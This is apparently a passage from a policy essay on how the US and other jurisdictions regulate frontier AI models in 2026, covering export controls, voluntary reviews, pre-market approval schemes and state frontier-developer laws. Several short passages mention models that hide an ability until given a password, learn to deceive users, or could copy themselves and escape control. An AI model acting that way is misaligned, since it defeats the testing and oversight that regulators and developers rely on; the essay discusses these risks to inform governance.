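OpenAI, the next developer to release a major model, announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote that officials had asked for a "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

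OpenAI had agreed to the restriction, and no published order required it. But the government had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat the request as optional. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step and, according to Axios, said such reviews were not sustainable.

Kessler made the pressure fairly explicit in July. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

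On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the finished framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, which made smaller AI companies unhappy. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

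The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Anthropic had promised in June to give the government early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to assign staff to help test it. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the government reviewed a model released since August, how long the review took or what changes it requested, unless the developer discloses this.

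### The September joint commitment

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

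- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The commitment covers more dangers than the executive order, including biological and chemical threats. It also applies during training, whereas the June order concerned only access to finished models. But it gives no official the power to delay a release, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's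 *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes this as a step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. For now, a company could skip its outside audit without being fined, though it would risk embarrassment.

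The three measures of 2026 give quite different answers to the five questions:

| | June export order | Executive Order 14409 | September joint commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Anthropic | Developers that choose to take part | The six companies that signed |
| What act does it concern? | Giving foreigners access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Releasing a model with advanced cyber abilities | Training and deploying frontier models |
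| Which authority has jurisdiction? | The Commerce Department | The NSA designates models, and several agencies designed the review | None |
| What duty follows? | Obtain a licence | None, though developers can offer up to 30 days' access | Keep four layers of controls and audits |
| What happens on breach? | Criminal and civil penalties | No penalty in the order | No legal penalty |

### Is this a licensing system?

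The June order required Anthropic to have a licence, but only for foreign users. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 did not involve a licence requirement, because no known order prohibited OpenAI from releasing the model to everyone on 26 June.

The Center for American Progress argues that the measures together amount to "de facto" licensing. In its view, the administration decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Evidence from the summer supports much of this. Two leading developers held back their best models until officials were satisfied, and Anthropic kept seeking the government's agreement over Mythos after the licence requirement had ended.

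The description fits less well if a developer is willing to refuse, because the government would then have to use export controls again, and a court might find that they do not cover API access. Just Security argues that judges would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme with no plausible basis in a statute. The arrangement is therefore best described as a voluntary review backed by a licensing threat of doubtful legality. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in June, and a company in that position may not want to spend months finding out whether the threat is lawful.

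The government can also apply pressure as a customer. Tillipman explains that an agency could give extra credit to bidders whose AI models have been through the review, and later make the review a minimum requirement for a contract. A software company that sells to the government would then require the developer that supplies its model to go through the review, even if that developer had no government contract.

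FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as guidance on how agencies should approve those services and became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and Congress eventually wrote it into law. This route has a firmer legal basis than the June order, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys. It would have less effect on a developer that could do without selling to the government, either directly or through other companies.

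### Notice, standards and court review

Under an ordinary licensing system, companies know in advance what they need permission for and how to get it. Anthropic had at most a few hours' warning. The company said that officials gave it only verbal evidence of the problem and that the letter did not explain the national-security concern in any detail. The House members asked Lutnick when his department had first raised the issue and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond.

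They also asked what standard the department had applied. This matters because Anthropic claimed that competing models could do the same things. If so, either those models should have needed licences too or Fable should not have needed one. The executive order does not solve this problem, since the threshold for a covered model is classified. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick made the standard even less predictable by reserving the right to change the list of approved Mythos users at any time.

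Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn from them. Tillipman accepts this but argues that the government should publish the standard and its general method, so that developers could judge whether a new model was likely to qualify. She would put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of the public standard, with the NSA supplying classified information about threats. CAISI has tested models under public agreements with developers since 2024.

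Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress offers the example of a President who gives his own party's national committee a new model before an election and denies it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without published rules for choosing trusted partners, the excluded party might never find out. Just Security worries more about competition, because the large developers help write the rules and can use them to keep out smaller ones.

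Court review is also limited. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion tried to do, but not that the decision was merely arbitrary. An informal request is even harder to challenge. If OpenAI agrees to delay a model, there is no order for a judge to cancel, and a customer who loses access has no obvious party to sue.

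Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing temporary category on the export-control list, 0Y521, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. The same rule would then apply to every developer, but the dispute over API access would remain.

### The case for emergency powers

The government should have some power to act quickly. If a model could help thousands of people attack hospitals or power grids, officials could not wait months for a new regulation. The developer might also be the wrong one to decide whether to take the model offline, since it would lose money and customers every day the model was down. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that Commerce's action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

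Anthropic supports such a power too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments show unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company's complaint in June was about both the process and the facts.

Export law is a poor basis for this power because it depends on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners, it could have obeyed the order and still left Fable available to American criminals. An emergency statute should therefore restrict access to a model regardless of nationality, with exceptions for people who need it for defence or repairs. The statute could do little about a model whose weights are already public.

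The Atlantic Council proposes that, before suspending a widely used model, the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. A suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would assess the model, and BIS could act only on CAISI's written finding.

The expiry date would not have helped Anthropic, because the controls on its models lasted 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than other models that could find the same flaws. But requiring "ongoing" harm seems too strict. A government that learned of a serious weakness before anyone had exploited it would have to wait for the first attack before acting. A better test would be a strong likelihood of severe harm soon.

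The Center for American Progress would add access to the courts and perhaps let Congress overturn a restriction. A judge could hear an urgent challenge within days and examine classified evidence in private, so court review need not make an emergency power useless. Members of Congress have introduced bills on shutdown powers.

Emergency powers could also discourage developers from sharing information with the government. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may tell CAISI less if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown, and suggests that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. Congress could require developers to report serious weaknesses, so that a company could not avoid scrutiny by withholding them.

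## Pre-market approval on the model of drugs, aircraft and reactors

The June order stopped people from using a model that Anthropic had already released. By contrast, American law forbids anyone to sell or operate a new drug, aircraft or nuclear reactor until its maker has shown a regulator that it is safe enough. Senators, AI executives and a White House adviser have suggested something similar for frontier models. Congress would have to pass a new law, because none of the existing approval laws covers a general-purpose AI model.

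Carpenter (2024) stresses in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that approval regulation combines compulsory experiments with a veto over the product. Many governments require a form or a fee before a business can open, and many products undergo safety tests, but these count as approval regulation only if permission depends on the tests.

### Drugs

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common strep medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence that a drug is safe, and in 1962 also required evidence that it works.

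A company now goes through five steps:

1. It tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for human trials. The FDA has up to 30 days to review the plan.
2. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers.
3. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients, eventually thousands of them.
4. The company submits all its results, and FDA reviewers decide within six to ten months.
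5. After approval, the company reports side effects, and the FDA can demand more trials or take the drug off the market.

A drug company must produce "substantial evidence" that its drug works for a stated use, and the drug's benefits must outweigh its risks. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical time in the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years.

A company that changes an approved drug does not always have to repeat the full approval process. It needs approval in advance for a major change to how it makes the drug, but can describe a minor one in its annual report. To market the drug for a new use, it needs new evidence, usually from new trials. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has not approved.

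For a frontier model, the equivalent would be to give access in stages, first to the company's own testers, then to outside experts, then to selected customers, and finally to the public. Anthropic's release of Mythos to selected partners looked a little like a Phase II trial, though no regulator designed it. An AI regulator could probably skip the test of effectiveness, since customers can judge for themselves whether a model is useful.

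### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design, known as a type, and one approval covers every plane built to it. The manufacturer consults the FAA early, and they agree on the certification basis, which lists every requirement the design must meet, and on a plan of tests to show that it meets them. The manufacturer then tests prototypes on the ground and in the air, with FAA pilots flying some of the tests. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate.

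Many of the requirements are precise. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a two-engine plane that has reached 400 feet after take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. If a design has features that the rules do not cover, the FAA adds special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32, including one for the stairs between its decks.

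A manufacturer that changes a plane can usually amend the existing certificate and test only what the change affects. A firm that modifies someone else's design can apply for a supplemental certificate. The FAA requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that it would have to re-examine nearly the whole design.

Pre-market approval can go wrong, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had the plane certified as an amendment to a 1960s design, and the FAA did not fully understand its new flight-control software, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

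A frontier model resembles an aircraft type because a developer runs many identical copies of it, and one certificate could cover them all. But an AI regulator would have much less to put in the certification basis. For example, engineers know how steeply a plane needs to climb, but there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give someone making a virus.

### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally licenses a reactor twice. A company first applies for a construction permit, with a preliminary safety analysis of the site and the design. Once the plant is nearly complete, the company needs an operating licence, based on a final analysis. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence before building, but they must still show before loading fuel that they built the plant as promised.

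Nobody can test a reactor by melting it down, so much of the evidence consists of calculations. These must show, for instance, that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit after a sudden loss of coolant. The operator also tests the finished equipment and then raises the power in steps. The general standard is "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety.

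The operator of a licensed reactor must evaluate changes to the plant in writing. It can make a change without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change would at most minimally increase the likelihood or severity of an accident and passes a few other tests. Otherwise it must ask the NRC to amend the licence. President Trump ordered the commission in 2025 to rewrite its rules, so some of these details may change.

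For AI, the construction permit would become permission to train a model, and the operating licence permission to use it. This makes most sense if a finished model is dangerous even before its release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the NRC's requirement for built-in accident prevention applies directly to AI. Their examples are keeping a model's computers off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the model out.

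### Where a model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if legislators applied it simplistically. One problem is defining the product. An approved drug stays the same molecule, but a developer may change a model's weights, instructions or surrounding software every few weeks, and its customers make changes too.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. Drug regulators usually know what to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. (With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of patients.)

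The same calculation gives less assurance about an AI model. If a model gave no dangerous answers to a million test questions, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers would be about 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that answered a billion questions a day could still give about 3,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also works only if users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did, and an attacker looks for questions that nobody tested.

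A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, so a trial of several thousand patients can reveal a lot. But if an AI model helped someone release a contagious virus, most of the victims might never have used the model, and a trial among its users would be unlikely to give any warning.

A drug has a single sponsor that prepares the application and is responsible for the results, whereas responsibility for an AI product is spread among many firms. One company may train a model, another may rent out the computers, and a third may fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised examples).

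A model can also cause harm before its release, so approval at the point of sale comes too late. Salvador is especially worried about theft, because anyone who copies a finished model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. A developer could also secretly use an unapproved model inside the company.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation altogether. They expect better tests, and experience with other AI rules, to solve some of these problems. In his earlier draft, Carpenter suggested that governments could try parts of the system without committing to a full FDA-style regulator.

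### Approval points in "Certified Safe"

Salvador's detailed scheme borrows mainly from the FAA. He imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Energy Department, with authority over any developer that plans to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. No model had reached that threshold when he wrote, but some have since.

| Phase | What happens | What the developer needs to continue |
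|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer plans the model and consults the regulator | A report of how much computing it will use |
| Before training | The developer predicts how the model's abilities will grow, and secures its data centres | A training authorisation |
| Training | The developer compares saved versions of the model with its predictions, while both sides write the requirements and test plan | Agreed requirements, an agreed plan and a final model |
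| Showing compliance | The developer runs the tests, and the regulator repeats some of them with full access to the model | Approval to deploy |
| After deployment | The developer reports incidents, and the regulator inspects it and helps to retest the model | Continued compliance |

The training authorisation goes furthest beyond the FDA's approach to drugs. If a model turned out more capable than the developer had predicted, the developer would have to revise its forecast and might have to tighten security. If the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training, a board of officials and independent experts could order a pause. A developer would have good reason to forecast carefully, because overestimating would mean paying for unnecessary security and underestimating could interrupt training.

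The final approval would state where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment would be illegal. The regulator could fine a developer that broke the conditions, or suspend or revoke its approval.

Salvador thinks the regulator could easily detect secret training, because few data centres are large enough for it. He is much less confident that anyone could write a complete list of safety requirements or prove that a model meets them. A developer might also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during official tests. Researchers have shown that a model can hide an ability until it receives a password. Regulators learned the truth about Volkswagen from an employee, and Salvador wants strong protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

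The threshold would also become outdated quickly. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (weights), but by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion outperformed it. Epoch AI estimates that training costs halve every eight months. If better algorithms explained all of that fall, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need an eighth as many in two years, and would escape regulation unless officials lowered the threshold.

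### One model, several changes

Suppose a developer discovers a trick that gets past the safeguards of an approved model already in use, and fine-tunes the model to resist it. Under Salvador's scheme, the developer would notify the regulator and repeat a sample of the tests but would not need new approval, and the model would normally stay in use. This is sensible, because waiting for permission would leave the weakness open for longer.

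In June the developer trains Atlas on thousands of programming problems, and Atlas becomes much better at finding software flaws. Salvador does not say exactly how to treat a large update like this. His threshold counts all the computing that goes into a model, including fine-tuning, so the improved Atlas would exceed it even if the new training was fairly small. The developer should probably have to get a new training authorisation before it starts the training and a new deployment approval before it releases the result. The 737 MAX is a good reason not to let a developer describe a major new ability as a minor amendment.

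In August a medical software company fine-tunes Atlas through the API. Under the FAA's approach, the company would have to apply for a supplemental certificate, but a developer may have thousands of such customers. Salvador would address fine-tuning when the model is first approved for deployment. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, testers should try to make it dangerous by fine-tuning it themselves. The medical company would then need no approval of its own if the developer's approval allowed fine-tuning.

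In October the same company connects Atlas to software that controls laboratory equipment. Atlas's weights stay the same, so a rule that applied only to changed weights would miss this. Something similar happened in 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released plug-ins for ChatGPT, when outside programmers built Auto-GPT, which could use the internet and source code. Salvador would retest a model periodically with the latest tools, but the next test might come months after the connection. A safer deployment approval would list the permitted kinds of tool, so that the developer had to ask before supporting a more dangerous kind.

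Under the reactor rule on changes, a developer could evaluate each change in writing and apply for approval only if it added more than minimal risk. Since 2022, medical-device law has allowed a manufacturer to get approval for a plan of future changes and then make them without asking again. Either approach would save the regulator from reviewing every small update, but both require someone to measure how much risk a change adds.

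### From the 2023 Senate hearing to the "FDA for AI"

Licensing became a prominent proposal on 16 May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman replied, "We've been calling for this," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

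Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licences. Developers would have to undergo independent audits and pass specific tests, such as one for whether a model could copy itself and escape. He thought a licensing threshold based on computing power would be easiest to apply, but preferred one based on what a model can do. He did not think the models available at the time needed a licence.

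Marcus wanted an FDA-style review before any model was released to, say, 100 million people, and an agency that could recall it afterwards. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Senator Mazie Hirono saw a difficulty with regulating by use, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework for an AI law, but Congress did not enact it. President Biden's executive order that autumn required some developers to report test results but not to get a licence. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office.

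The idea returned after Anthropic announced Mythos. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which risky models would come out only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Later that day Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026)).

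The draft order was very different from drug approval. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, notes that a leaked draft made the reviews voluntary and already contained the clause against compulsory licensing. It also gave the testing to the NSA, which works mostly in secret. The FDA, by contrast, is a civilian agency that consults the public on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

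Some of the industry opposed even this. When Trump called off the signing on 21 May, he said that the order "could have been a blocker". Görgen, citing the Washington Post, writes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump eventually signed a voluntary order, Executive Order 14409. Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier, said that it "gets the balance right", according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

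In an essay on 10 June, Amodei proposed rules that went well beyond the order. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed regulating them much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Independent testers would have to examine each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a dangerous model or reverse its release. Anthropic published a draft bill on testing alongside the essay.

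Amodei favoured transparency alone in 2023 and 2024 because he thought the risks were too unclear to regulate well. He warned from Anthropic's experience that a rigid list of requirements could direct 95 per cent of compliance work to things that hardly matter. He thinks Mythos has now made the danger clear enough for binding rules. His view is easier to accept for cyberattacks than for loss of control, where there is less agreement about what to test.

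### Delay, incumbents and favouritism

Developers recently released six models in three months, according to an article in Lawfare. A six-to-ten-month review like the FDA's would be far too slow to keep up. It would also take longer than the gap between closed and downloadable models, which Epoch AI estimates at about four months. A Chinese developer could publish an equally capable model while an American developer waited for approval.

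Salvador would save time by planning the tests during training and having the developer submit results as they arrive. Only the remaining tests and the final review would then delay the release. Congress could also set a deadline, as it did for the FDA in 1938. But Salvador still considers the possible harm to America's lead in AI one of the most serious problems with his scheme. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, called testing before release a "reasonable idea" but said it could slow development considerably (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

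A delay of a few weeks seems acceptable for a model with dangerous new abilities, even if a foreign competitor will match it within months. Banks and hospitals could use the time to fix the weaknesses such a model can find. A longer delay is harder to justify if the regulator cannot stop the competitor.

Licensing might also protect the largest developers from competition. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin was surprised to hear big companies plead for regulation, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Salvador thinks the burden on small firms is easy to solve, because a high threshold would exempt any company that cannot spend very large sums on training. But if officials lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, it would begin to cover smaller firms, which might need help paying for testing.

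Regulators may also come to like a concentrated industry because, as Carpenter notes, approval regulation is more feasible with fewer producers. Developers that publish their weights would be in the most difficult position, because they could submit a model for testing but could not obey an order to recall it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes political favouritism more than a theoretical danger. A government that can withhold approval can use that power to punish a critic. The Lawfare article warned that even the voluntary order gave officials a way to favour some companies over others, but supported the order on the grounds that the cyber threat was serious enough. Amodei would confine the government's power to the four risks he identifies.

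That limit would make an openly political refusal harder, but a developer might still censor itself. Carpenter observes that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well toward the FDA because their future profits depend on it approving their next drugs. A developer that needed several approvals a year would have the same reason to be honest with its regulator, but also a reason not to criticise the government. Independent testers who publish their results would help, since an official who wanted to punish a developer would have to overrule them in public.

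### Licensing speech in advance

A law that requires permission before someone may speak is a prior restraint. Courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties after the speech, so a pre-market approval law would face a First Amendment challenge if releasing a model counts as speech.

Mark and Scher think First Amendment protection depends on which part of the technology the law controls. In their view, the amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and the text that people produce with a model's help, but probably not the weights. They also think a model has no speech rights of its own.

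They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s, and the government said he needed an export licence to publish it. A federal district court held that the program was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 about source code, which people can read, but did not extend its ruling to object code. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

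Weights look more like object code here, as they do in export law. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a developer could argue that restricting a tool for producing speech restricts the speech itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, although paper and ink are not speech. Courts have not yet settled which of these comparisons applies to weights.

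The choice of tests also affects the legal risk. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon measures a dangerous ability. Salvador's requirements would also cover bias and misinformation, and a regulator that refused to approve a model because of its answers on those subjects would come close to judging opinions. After *Chiles v. Salazar*, such a refusal would be very vulnerable in court, so Amodei's shorter list of risks is safer.

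An approval law could survive even if a court treated the release of a model as speech. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, from an "administrative" one, which courts allow if it has adequate procedures. They class a ban on publishing AI research as classic and the licensing of models as administrative.

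The strictest version of those procedures comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the law did not protect the film. Any restraint before the court's decision had to be brief. In drug approval, by contrast, the company must prove that its drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the *Freedman* rules, an AI regulator would have to approve a model within a short, fixed period or persuade a judge that it was dangerous. That would seriously handicap the regulator if the main worry was a harm nobody knew how to measure.

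A court might apply a more lenient rule to tests that ignore a model's opinions. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large gatherings in its parks without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the city did not consider what people planned to say. The Court still required clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court. Congress could meet these conditions by naming the risks in the statute and requiring public test standards, a quick decision, written reasons and a fast appeal.

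Mark and Scher add that regulators should define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the constitutional right to a fair hearing can depend on it. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training with the regulator's permission has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only submitted a plan. A developer would also need to know which test its model had failed, so the government would have difficulty defending a refusal based on a classified benchmark like the NSA's.

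## The frontier developer as a new legal category

An approval law for AI has to define when a changed model becomes a new one, which is difficult. Legislators can avoid much of that difficulty by placing duties on the company that makes the models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define a "frontier developer", and the sponsors of a similar bill in Congress are rewriting it. The European Union instead defined a class of models and gave special duties to the companies that provide them.

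### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for entity-based regulation, which places duties on a certain kind of company instead of on a single model or use. Their proposal is aimed at the five to ten American firms that build the most capable systems. Much of their case is that laws triggered by a model or a use work badly.

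One alternative is to regulate any model that took a lot of computing to train. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a later version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The same autumn, OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning and the extra computing it spent on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, even though it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

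Counting the operations is also hard. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. If a covered model designed a more efficient successor, the regulator would also have to decide whether the successor was covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that these questions can be answered, but that different states could easily answer them differently.

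A law could instead cover developers whose models have specific dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive users. But developers would then have a reason not to look for those traits, because finding one would bring them under the law.

Regulating uses has other problems. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have made many businesses write impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a business might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Rules on use also do little about a model that learns during training to deceive people, since its users usually can't detect this.

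Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. One model might be a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model at the same company has the knowledge but not the skill. A regulator that examined each model separately could miss the risk of using them together.

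Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. A shipped drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A model with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank's product, because people keep finding new ways to attack it and the developer has to keep watching for them.

Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer might have to report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in the systems it was training, storing or running. It would also report important decisions between those regular reports. This approach avoids having to rule on whether an update had created a new model. Someone would still have to judge which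 decisions were important, but that seems easier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be. Their examples range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They also admit that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this.

They do accept, as a sensible intermediate step, a hybrid in which training one large model subjects a developer to company-wide duties. All three states have chosen something close to that.

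### Four definitions

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It added California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither the New York nor the Illinois law takes effect until 2027.

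AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define frontier developers in almost the same way. A frontier developer is a person or company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

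The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest model rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the provider can try to rebut that presumption. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable, so EU law could deal with a model like o1-mini better than the state laws can.

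| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
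| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Authority | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European Commission |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model | As in California, plus an ownership filing | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and keep it secure |
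| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so they would not cover most of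 what the Pentagon wanted to do with Claude.

The American penalties are small relative to the largest companies' revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in revenue equal to California's maximum penalty for one violation about every 16 minutes. Three per cent of its revenue for that half-year would be $489 million. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that only the attorney general can collect the California penalty. The other two states do not let private citizens sue under their acts either.

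The EU has had more trouble fitting ChatGPT into its platform law, the Digital Services Act, which gives extra duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT easily passes that threshold, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for its search feature alone in the six months to September 2025. But a platform under the act stores what users post and shows it to the public, while ChatGPT writes private answers. It resembles a search engine when it looks things up on the web, but not when it helps someone write a poem. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to treat ChatGPT as a search engine and, if so, how much of the service to include. The AI Act avoids this problem because its definition does not depend on what the customer is doing.

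### One company under four laws

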